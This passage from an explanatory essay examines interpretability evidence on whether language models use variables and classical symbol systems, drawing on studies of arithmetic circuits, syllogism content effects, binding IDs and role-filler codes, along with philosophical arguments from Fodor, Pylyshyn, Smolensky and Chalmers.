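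In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) supplied part of the missing step. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron writes a vector, and the sum of a group's vectors points to the right place on that group's circle. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In tasks about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 take one reading mainly from the first number and the other mainly from the second, which is the kind of product the identity requires. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP instead cut it only to 86%.

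Llama uses the same neurons to answer "What month is six months after August?" It adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating along its circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they patched in the other direction, it usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The addition step therefore works the same way whether the numbers stand for months, hours or only themselves, which is a form of content-independence.

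One weakness in the evidence is that the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal to change the answer by moving the sum along them. Goodfire's plain-language account of its own work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### One sum along two paths

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths:

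| Path | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | something near 36 and something near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The model never carries a 1 between columns because the rough path already accounts for the tens.

The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses in surprising places. For example, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry for 6 + 9 helps the model predict that the year is 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. Replacing the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changes the prediction to 1998.

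Of these three accounts, only rotation describes an algorithm in the ordinary sense, a single procedure that works for every pair of numbers. The bag of heuristics combines rules that each cover only some pairs. Claude's method is an algorithm at the top level, since it splits the problem and recombines the results, but its parts are tables and estimates. Column addition is somewhat similar in that it also relies on a memorised table for single digits.

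The accounts may also overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum leaves a certain remainder can be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a rotation when combined with the rest of its group. This probably explains some of the disagreement about the same models, though it doesn't account for neurons that respond to ranges such as 150 to 180. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem. Models that split numbers into single digits must do something different, because they first have to assemble each number from its digits.

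### When people and models believe the conclusion

In logic, whether an argument is valid depends only on its form. Consider this one:

- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
- Therefore some students are professors.

Most people see that it is invalid, but they often accept the same argument when it ends with "some students write essays", because that conclusion is believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that several models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, also tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. With nonsense words, both models and people leaned slightly towards "valid", but their answers still depended on the argument's form. On much easier inferences, such as going from "puddles are bigger than seas" to "seas are smaller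 than puddles", content made little difference to accuracy.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested newer models. These are the shares of correct answers for two of them, with and without written reasoning:

| Argument | Qwen2.5 32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | Qwen3 14B, immediate answer | Qwen3 14B, written reasoning |
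|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The content effect is measured as the average advantage of arguments in which belief and logic agree. For Qwen2.5 32B, it is (39.1 + 30.5)/2, or 34.8 percentage points, without written reasoning and 9.6 points with it. In Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, the effect nearly disappears with written reasoning, falling from 21.3 points to 1.4.

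Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. They subtracted the average vector for "invalid" judgments from the average for "valid" ones, and did the same for statements that a model judged false or true. The two directions were similar, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 means identical). Adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid. Models whose two directions were more similar tended to show a stronger content effect.

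The directions for two other yes-or-no tasks were far less similar, so the similarity isn't only due to both tasks having a positive and a negative answer. However, adding the validity and truth directions changed answers only in late layers, where the model may already be choosing between words, and "valid" and "true" are related words. The experiment is good evidence that the two judgments interfere with each other, but weaker evidence that a model confuses them while working through the argument.

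*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* reports that earlier researchers traced a three-stage circuit for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises like the one about students. The circuit suppresses the term that links the premises and moves the remaining information to the answer. Additional attention heads carry beliefs about the world and contaminate the result. If this is right, a model can have a mechanism that follows the form of an argument and still give the wrong answer because of these other heads.

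### Common answers and rare ones

A rule for decoding a message should work equally well whether or not the message is a likely sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and four co-authors asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A follow-up in 2024 tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It did much better, but its accuracy on the same task still ranged from 92% for likely text to 47% for unlikely text. Both models are old, and the gap may well be smaller in current ones.

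The residual stream makes this kind of interference easy. Suppose that a decoding mechanism favours the right word by 2 logits, while the model's general next-word statistics favour a more common word by 3. The model adds the two contributions and outputs the common word, even though the decoding mechanism worked correctly. Griffiths and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which training-data statistics interfere with systematic reasoning, and they point out that people's prior expectations affect their reasoning too.

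### Compositional codes that fail on new combinations

Most of the networks that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested have a compositional code, which combines words and roles systematically. Yet many networks have trouble with familiar words in new positions, which such a code should make easy to handle. McCoy and colleagues cite Kim and Linzen (2020), who trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

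McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce a compositional code only for the combinations that occur in it. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method for learning one vector per word. Its vectors are famous for equations such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Later researchers have questioned how well these equations hold. Even if they do hold, word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design makes related words have related vectors. Training moves the vector for "queen" to the right place because "queen" occurs in the training text. If we removed the word, its vector would never move there, and the equation would fail. All the trained vectors would still be compositional, but the system could not produce the missing one.

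This thought experiment applies only partly to transformers, because a transformer computes its vector for "hedgehog as object" from parts that it also uses for other words. But those parts may not work for every word. Boix-Adserà and colleagues showed that training can fit a copying layer to the directions of familiar symbols and leave it useless for a new symbol.

Exoo and colleagues' small transformer is a more direct example. For a long time during training, it often failed when a variable was on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared before. So a transformer can have the gap that McCoy and colleagues describe, but more training can close it, as it did here.

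### Broken mechanisms and unused ones

A model can give a wrong answer because a mechanism computed the wrong thing, because the mechanism worked but another part of the model corrupted its result, or because the model never used the mechanism on that input. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, and critics of language models often treat all three as proof that the mechanism is missing.

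According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gets every month question right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% right over all sums up to 96. These scores alone don't show whether the model fails to add or fails to convert the sum to a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state from wrongly answered questions into addition problems, the correct sum came out 63% of the time. In many of these cases, then, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could have computed 30 and still not answered June.

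It is harder to show that a model has failed to use a mechanism. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same arithmetic problems in bare symbols, Python code and words. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the states of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the states of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

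They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The shared neurons are good evidence for the first claim. The repairs are weaker evidence for the second than they seem, because both runs have the same correct answer and these neurons promote it, so copying their states may simply copy the answer. Copying from an earlier layer, before a probe can read the answer, would better test whether the failed run could have computed it.

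The syllogisms may be another case of an unused ability. With the same weights, Qwen3 14B scores 60.9% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions when it answers at once, and 92.5% when it writes its reasoning first. But the mechanism itself can also fail. When the bag of heuristics gives a wrong answer, the relevant neurons are present but don't boost the right number enough.

People fail in similar ways. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test it, one must turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. Lampinen and colleagues report that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got this right less than half the time. Many more people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Mathematicians presumably understand "if", so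 the same kind of mistake shouldn't settle whether a model does.

### Symbols on the page

Written reasoning helps partly because text is an external symbol system that a model can use. A vector can be a mixture of 7 and 3, but when the model writes the result down, it has to choose one token, which later steps can look up exactly. Each new token also gives the model another pass through all its layers, so the number of layers no longer limits how many lookups it can do in sequence.

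This has enabled models to write proofs that now settle mathematical problems open for decades. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They are evidence against the view that language models can't do exact symbolic work at all.

But the proofs don't show whether there are symbols inside the network, because Lean keeps track of every variable and rejects any step that breaks a rule. A model that uses a mixture of rules and guesswork can therefore produce a correct proof if it proposes good steps often enough and can replace the bad ones. It still has to read its own text and continue it sensibly, which probably takes some of the copying and binding mechanisms described earlier, but a finished proof doesn't show which ones.

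When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This symbolic procedure is correct, but the model didn't use it to produce the answer. Because a model's written explanation can differ this much from its computation, researchers who want to find out how a model handles a variable in a proof would have to experiment on the vectors behind a single step. For example, they could swap the bindings of two variables and check whether the next line changes to match.

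## Do these networks implement symbol systems?

If swapping two bindings changes a model's answer to match, the model uses something like variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for more than variables in 1988. They were arguing against connectionists, who explain the mind with neural networks, and their argument is a dilemma:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
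2. Suppose that a network's representations have no parts. Then the two thoughts have nothing in common inside it, and a network could easily have one without the other. The theory fails to explain systematicity.
3. Suppose instead that the representations have parts, and that the network's processes respond to how the parts fit together. Then the network does explain systematicity, but only because it runs a symbol system. It describes the hardware and is no rival theory of the mind.

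To escape the argument, connectionists would need a network that explains systematic thought without implementing a language of thought, as *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, calls it. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) objected that the argument wrongly assumed connectionists did not use structured representations, when many were trying to build them into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models that supposedly met the challenge, but finds it generally unclear whether they did.

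### What makes a system classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn set two requirements for what they call "classical" symbol systems. First, complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Second, processes respond to this structure. For example, a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" applies to anything of that form, however long P is.

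They illustrate this with two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, it writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". On the tape, the symbol A is part of the longer expression, but in the network only the first node's label contains "A", not the node itself. Relabelling the nodes therefore doesn't affect how the network behaves, while changing the symbols on the tape does affect what the classical machine does.

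Fodor and Pylyshyn require the parts of a complex symbol to have physical counterparts that cause the system's behaviour. But a classical system doesn't need explicit rules and may do many things at once, so working in parallel without a list of rules doesn't count against a transformer being one.

### When a system runs a program

The second half of the dilemma depends on what it takes to implement a symbol system. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), a philosophy paper dating from 1993, gives the widely cited answer that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

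The condition has to be strict because almost anything meets a loose one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that nearly any object implements every simple program of a certain kind. If a rock is in a slightly different state every second, we could call its first state "x is 7", its second "y is 7" and its third "7 printed", and the rock would have run the three-line program. Chalmers replies that the right states have to follow one another in every possible case, not just in the run that happened. If x had been 3, the next state would have to be "y is 3", and nothing about the rock ensures that it would be.

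Chalmers also requires the system to have a separate part for each part of the computation. A system with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each must lead to the right next state. Hardly any object will meet that condition by accident. A system can implement several computations at once, as a computer runs a clock and a text editor, but it won't implement every computation.

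Deciding what counts as a part is harder. Chalmers thinks it natural to require that each part occupy a distinct physical region, but he allows that there may be alternatives. Many networks would fail this requirement. In the tiny network for "*p* and *q*" described earlier, each hidden number mixes *p* and *q*, and only a rotation separates them.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore allows researchers to translate a network's state into new variables before comparing it with an algorithm. The translation must be reversible, and interventions on the network and on the algorithm must have matching effects, which is the condition for causal abstraction described earlier.

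One example shows how permissive a reversible translation can be. A circuit judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One hidden unit records whether the first pair match, and the other computes the final answer from all four objects at once. No unit records whether the second pair match, but they match exactly when the two hidden units agree. A reversible translation can therefore describe the circuit as judging each pair and then comparing the judgments. To change only the judgment about the first pair, however, a researcher would have to hold one unit at a set value and rewire the other.

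### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, almost any network implements any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
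- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If a layer's state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would. If every output has some state that leads to it, the map can then select the state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and turn the selected state into an output.

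This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They trained a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm fitted perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

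They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while the fit of a linear map improved roughly as the model did. The fit of the eight-layer map therefore did not show whether the model had learned anything.

In a trained network that compared two pairs of objects, the choice of map changed the conclusions. The variables for equality seemed to fade in the third layer with linear maps, but fitted almost perfectly in every layer with the more powerful map.

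### Limits on the map

Limiting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, prevents most of this, because a rotation can't run an algorithm by itself. The limit also suits transformers because attention heads and MLPs start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that a linear map can find. But networks can store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. These maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned a little of the task.

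Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their powerful map on one set of names and tested it on another, it fit poorly. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples or that a learned map will work on other material.

Geiger and colleagues would still say that a network implements an algorithm under an unrestricted map, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But they argue that such a claim explains little unless it also predicts what happens in new cases. For example, if a child uses a general algorithm to judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, the algorithm should also work for arrows pointing up and down. This requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something the child already uses to deal with new objects, not to a pattern that a researcher can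 find only by using such a map.

The triviality result does little to weaken the main findings about transformers. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of whole attention heads and needed no map. Feng and Steinhardt estimated binding IDs by averaging, then added them to the model's activations. McCoy and colleagues did fit a formula, but it also worked on word-role pairs they had withheld from the fitting.

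### The mechanisms against both lists

This table compares the main mechanisms with the four-point checklist for variables and, in the last two columns, with the classical requirements:

| | Same across values | Binding | Indirection | Affects the answer | Contains its parts | Responds to structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | No variable | Token and neighbour | Yes | Yes, in small models | Pairs only | Only to order |
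| Binding IDs | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pairs only | Only to shared indices |
| Three-stage circuit | Mostly | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Only to which items match |
| Role-filler codes | Yes | Yes | Little evidence | Usually | Disputed | Not traced |
| Tree geometry | Partly | Links words | No evidence | In some models | No vector for phrases | Unclear |

The mechanisms qualify as variables much more clearly than as classical symbol systems, partly because most of the experiments used single tokens as values. A classical rule for ABA would work just as well if each A were a whole phrase, but Yang and colleagues' prompts had one token in each place, so their results can't show whether the heads would treat a phrase as one item. Smolensky and colleagues' compiled transformer does apply rules exactly to structured representations, but people wrote those rules.

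Role-filler codes come closest to meeting the first classical requirement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered a crude version, in which a network represents "John loves Mary" with three features: John-subject, loves and Mary-object. These features have no parts, so John-subject and John-object share only the spelling of their labels. The scheme also gives "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding features such as "John as the one who loves Mary" would help, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

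McCoy and colleagues have a good answer to the first objection. Their formula could predict the vectors for withheld pairs of words and roles, which would be impossible if each pair had an unrelated vector. One of their tests used two-clause sentences, like the one about John and Bill, and all seven language models passed it in their middle layers.

The second objection still applies, but less strongly. In their formula, "adjective of the subject" is a single role with its own vector, unrelated to the vector for "subject", so more deeply nested sentences need more roles. Tensor products allow roles made of other roles, but they quickly become enormous. According to Chuma and colleagues, Marcus calculated that five levels of nesting would take about ten million units, while a residual stream has only thousands of numbers at each position. A transformer would have to compress such a structure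 or spread it over many tokens.

### Are the parts of a sum really there?

Even a perfect role-filler code might not count as classical. In 1990, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to tensor products because a classical part has to be present whenever the whole is, as the word "John" is present whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". A sum of vectors doesn't contain those vectors in this way, any more than the number 12 contains a 5 and a 7. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the component vectors therefore can't cause anything the network does.

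In the same year, Tim van Gelder argued that a representation is compositional if a reliable procedure can build it from its parts and get them back out, even if it doesn't contain those parts the way a written sentence contains its words. Chuma and colleagues, who promote a memory design with exact unbinding, argue that if a representation can't be taken apart exactly, its parts were only mixed together. By that standard, a network whose codes fit the formula only approximately has no composition at all. That seems too strict for a code that researchers can edit with 90% success.

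These edits also weaken the claim that the parts can't cause anything. When McCoy and colleagues subtract one role-filler pair and add another, the model usually answers as if the input had changed in just that way. A critic could reply that only the whole vector acts on later layers, and that the division into pairs is the researcher's bookkeeping. Matrices do treat a sum as the sum of separate contributions:

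*M*(*a* + *b*) = *Ma* + *Mb*

But this is true however one divides the vector. To show that the model uses one particular division, researchers would have to find later heads that respond to the subject's term and ignore the object's, and DISCOVER doesn't trace later heads.

The objection is also weaker for transformers than for the networks of 1990, which often had to pack a whole structure into one vector. A transformer has a vector at every token, so in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome" the representations of Bob and Rome are in separate places, as classical parts would be. Only the tags that link them are added to other representations. Classical structure requires more than separate tokens, though. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a set of features has many subsets that aren't constituents, such as John and Mary without the verb, and the same is true of a row of tokens. The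 network would also have to mark "the dog that chased the cats" as one unit, and the evidence from tree geometry doesn't show that it does.

### Is symbol processing the only way?

Yang and colleagues see their results as vindicating the old claim that human-like reasoning needs symbols. They write that the results suggest networks acquire such abilities "only by developing their own form of symbol processing". This combines the claim that symbol-like mechanisms can produce abstract reasoning with the claim that no other mechanism can.

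There is good evidence for the first. Patching the three kinds of head changed the answers of Llama-3.1 70B as predicted, and removing them ruined its performance on ABA and ABB patterns. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are both sufficient and necessary for this task. "Sufficient" is a little strong, since the rest of the model was working normally during the patching. "Necessary" is fair for this model, but the result doesn't show that every system needs such heads to do the task.

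The evidence for the second claim is mostly a correlation. Nine models that solved the patterns had all three kinds of head, while the GPT-2 models did badly and mostly lacked the first kind. But the three-stage circuit is not the only solution, since Li and Webb's small transformers solved similar patterns with only the first kind, and their plain MLP had no attention heads.

A weaker version of the claim is that some token-independent code for the rule is necessary. Most of Li and Webb's networks had one. Those trained on 50 or 100 tokens were exceptions at first, since they solved new prompts even though swapping the average rule code hardly ever changed their answers. These networks may not have been reasoning abstractly, because they could rely on a small vocabulary. But if abstract reasoning means handling any token in the same way, then a network capable of it has, almost by definition,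 something inside that doesn't depend on the token.

Arithmetic is a harder case for the claim because it is a standard example of symbolic thought. If the account of Llama 3 8B as a bag of heuristics is right, the model gets about 95% of the tested problems correct by combining many partial rules rather than using one procedure for all numbers. Defenders of symbols can reply that the remaining errors are to be expected from a system without the real operation. They can say the same about models that judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

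The problem with this reply is that if every success counts as implementing symbols and every failure as lacking them, no network could be evidence against the classical view. Classicists therefore need to say in advance what they would look for inside a network. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, who defended the language of thought in 2023, offer such a list, including discrete constituents, roles that are independent of their fillers, and logical operators. The test with withheld pairs supports the independence of roles from fillers. The dispute about sums is about discrete constituents, and the mechanisms in the table provide hardly any evidence about logical operators such as "not" and "if". To test directly whether a common code for the rule is necessary, researchers could penalise any such code during training and see whether networks still learn to handle unfamiliar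 tokens.

Yang and colleagues' findings partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, but "vindication" is too strong a word. They found variables and indirection in networks that reason about simple patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required complex expressions with real constituents, and a variable that stands for "the first item" is not one.

### Learned or built in

Yang and colleagues also reject the view, which they attribute to Marcus and others, that networks need built-in symbol processing to reason abstractly as people do. Marcus thought the brain might store symbols in small circuits called registers, arranged in tree-like structures, and that genes would build these circuits without any need for learning. The transformers Yang and colleagues studied have no symbolic variables before training, so at least some of the relevant machinery can be learned.

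However, the networks did have some built-in structure. Yang and colleagues point out that attention, by design, compares tokens and separates where a head attends from what it retrieves. Li and Webb's results with altered transformers and a plain MLP suggest that neither feature is essential for very short patterns, but nobody has shown this for a large language model.

This does not settle whether people are born with symbols. McCoy and colleagues note that the training data may also matter, because people wrote it and may themselves use symbols. Language models also see orders of magnitude more language than children do. A learner born with some symbolic machinery might need much less, so Marcus's view could still be right about children even if it is wrong about transformers.

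## Approximate, hybrid and eliminative readings

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma leads to implementationalism, the view that a network can handle symbolic tasks only by running a symbol system. Eliminativism is the opposite view, that networks let us drop symbols from theories of the mind. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed a position between the two. Several commentators assumed that Smolensky must either hold one of these two views or be incoherent, an assumption he called the Extremist Fallacy.

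### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky compares symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics. Newton's laws are strictly false, but they are very accurate for large, slow objects, and quantum theory explains why. Similarly, the exact account of a network might describe its numbers and connections, while symbolic rules would hold only approximately and under certain conditions. Smolensky distinguishes this from implementation, in which the higher-level description is exact, as a Lisp program exactly describes, at its own level, any computer that properly runs it.

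Smolensky's position is called limitivism, after limits in mathematics. He lists several quantities that would have to become extreme for a network to behave exactly like a symbol system, including the strength of its connections. For example, an attention head gets closer to an exact lookup as its scores grow, but never quite reaches it. Doubling the scores in the earlier softmax example, from 4, 0 and 0 to 8, 0 and 0, raises the first position's weight from 96.5% to 99.93%.

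In another of his limits, the overlap between vectors stored in memory would have to shrink to zero. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that, in long lists, the codes for the middle items overlap and a model sometimes returns a neighbouring item.

McCoy and colleagues think limitivism is the view most likely to be correct. One of their two reasons is that their edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90% of the time, whereas edits to a true symbol system should always work. This is fairly weak evidence, because they calculated the edits from a fitted formula, and an error in the formula may explain a failed edit.

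### A decoder that prefers the idealised version

The experiment uses the decoder described earlier, which reconstructs a sentence from a language model's vector at the full stop. The sentences came from a small grammar with 80 nouns, 20 verbs and 10 adjectives. A typical one is "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." McCoy and colleagues trained the decoder on 200,000 sentences, tested it on 5,000 others, and counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. The decoder got 71% of the sentences right with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS.

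They separately fitted their role-filler formula to the same vectors, using each word's position from both ends of the sentence as its role. The decoder's accuracy rose to 96% when they gave it the formula's vectors instead of the real ones.

The decoder did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, even though it had trained only on real vectors and the formula merely imitates them. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the real vectors have a slightly imprecise symbolic structure, which the decoder learned to rely on, so a precise version of that structure improved its performance.

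A less interesting explanation is that the formula just removes noise. Suppose that the real vector for a sentence is

*h* = *s* + *e*

where *s* is the sum of the role-filler pairs and *e* is everything else. The researchers fitted the formula by minimising the average squared error, which tends to recover *s* and average away whatever doesn't follow the role-filler pattern. The decoder had learned to read *s* in the presence of *e*, so it naturally makes fewer mistakes when *e* is gone.

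But GPT-OSS computes essentially the same vector every time it reads the same sentence, so *e* isn't noise in the usual sense. *e* may contain information that is useful to GPT-OSS but only interferes with decoding, such as the likely topic of the next sentence.

The formula also has an unfair advantage because it starts from the sentence itself. If GPT-OSS's vector has lost an adjective, the formula puts it back. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful formula may contain information the network lacks, so part of the 25-point gain may come from information the researchers supplied.

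Still, removing noise can't be the full explanation. A formula with grammatical roles also averages away whatever doesn't fit, but the decoder did much worse with it. This was true even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out a parse of the sentence. So the vectors seem to have a structure based on word order, which the decoder uses. The experiment can't show whether this structure is itself imprecise, as limitivists believe, or precise but mixed with other information.

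As a rough check, if imprecise symbols were limiting GPT-OSS's accuracy, the model should also do better with the formula's vectors. It had plenty of room for improvement on syllogisms, but replacing its vectors for the problem hardly changed its accuracy, so the decoder's large gain did not carry over to the model. Its mistakes may arise later, when it works out the answer, in which case a cleaner version of the problem wouldn't help.

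### Every computer is approximate

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in a 1988 commentary on Smolensky, suggested that hardware matches any formal model only approximately. The voltages in a laptop's chips are never exactly the ones that stand for 0 and 1, yet we still say the laptop runs its programs. If this kind of approximation were enough for limitivism, laptops would only approximate symbol systems too.

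Digital circuits and transformers handle small errors differently. Digital circuits push each voltage back towards its standard value at every step, so a small deviation normally disappears before it can affect the program. Transformers do something similar when they output a token, because they have to choose one. Inside the network, however, errors can persist and affect the answer. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved one binding ID towards another, LLaMA 13B ended up guessing between the two values.

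The objection therefore holds for isolated failures, since a computer with a faulty memory chip might also fail one edit in ten. It is much less convincing when the errors follow a pattern that the symbolic description can't explain, such as confusion between neighbouring items. Geiger and colleagues define implementation in terms of causal abstraction, and by that standard a model might implement exact lookup for three items but only approximate it for twenty.

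A bigger problem for limitivism is that McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit. They mention unlimited training, network size and numerical precision, among others. If a network doesn't become more symbolic as it grows, a limitivist can say that size was the wrong limit. Limitivists need to specify a limit before anyone can test the theory.

### Symbols as a description of the task

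Another way to keep symbols without putting them inside the network is to say that they describe the problem it solves. Griffiths and colleagues make this argument using three levels of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr. In Marr's example of bird flight, aerodynamics explains why wings can lift a bird at all, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how the bird does it. For the three-line program, the levels look like this:

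| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the problem, and what is the ideal solution? | Print the value that y has after the assignments |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations produce the answer? | Follow y to x and x to 7, or look up the whole program in a table |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Computer chips, or neurons in a brain |

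(The terms are confusing, since implementationalism is mostly a claim about the algorithmic level.)

Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level and networks at the algorithmic level. Psychologists used to infer symbols in the mind from behaviour that networks now also show. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. People also depart from strict rules, and networks trained on many related tasks capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models. Symbols remain important in this account because the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, and we can't explain what they approximate without mentioning these symbolic systems.

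Almost everyone can accept the claim about the computational level, since it is true even of the table with 6,500 rows, which contains no variables. The disagreement is about the algorithmic level, where Taylor Webb and Thomas McCoy, who both co-wrote the paper, have helped find evidence for symbols. Webb worked on the three-stage circuit for ABA patterns and on the later study of how such codes form in training. McCoy led the 2026 work on role-filler codes, which concludes that symbols matter in networks' internal processing as well as in their training.

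Griffiths and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that making the case for symbols at the algorithmic level would require new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement them. They also discussed circuits that can be interpreted as processing symbols, but warned that these are often brittle. For example, the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name stops working after small changes in syntax.

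The later findings therefore weaken the general claim that the process is subsymbolic, though the claim may still be true of some tasks. The rules of column addition correctly describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers but not how it gets them. For binding, the symbolic description also applies to the process, because the pointers that researchers swap are part of it.

### General operations and specific knowledge

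To work out that Bob is in Bangkok, LLaMA 30B needed both a binding ID linking Bob to Thailand and the knowledge that Bangkok is Thailand's capital. The binding ID works the same way for any country, but the knowledge about the capital applies only to Thailand.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls these two styles non-content-specific and content-specific computation. In his account, a basic deep network has a large set of learned responses to inputs. This is a good model of what people do automatically, but he thinks human-like intelligence needs more. Some newer networks combine the two styles, for example by learning from rewards and also looking up records of past episodes. Shea argues that human reasoning with concepts combines them too, and that each style makes up for weaknesses of the other.

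Engineers designed the memory in those systems, whereas transformers seem to develop both styles through training. The small network that Wu, Geiger and Millière studied learned to follow chains of assignments but kept its shortcut for answers on the first line. In letter-string puzzles, Llama-3.1 70B seems to fetch the letter y by a general mechanism and then turn it into z using what it learned about the alphabet.

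Smolensky doubted a hybrid in which rules and intuition are separate components with different formalisms. He asked how the two would communicate, and how a skill would pass from one to the other with practice. For transformers, the first question has a good answer, since all their components read from and add to the same residual stream. The second is harder to answer. Smolensky expected people to begin with explicit rules and become intuitive through practice, but Wu and colleagues saw shortcuts come first and the general mechanism later.

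The boundary between the two styles is also unclear. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads mostly follow the variable but retain some information about the token. If most components are like this, the hybrid view begins to resemble limitivism.

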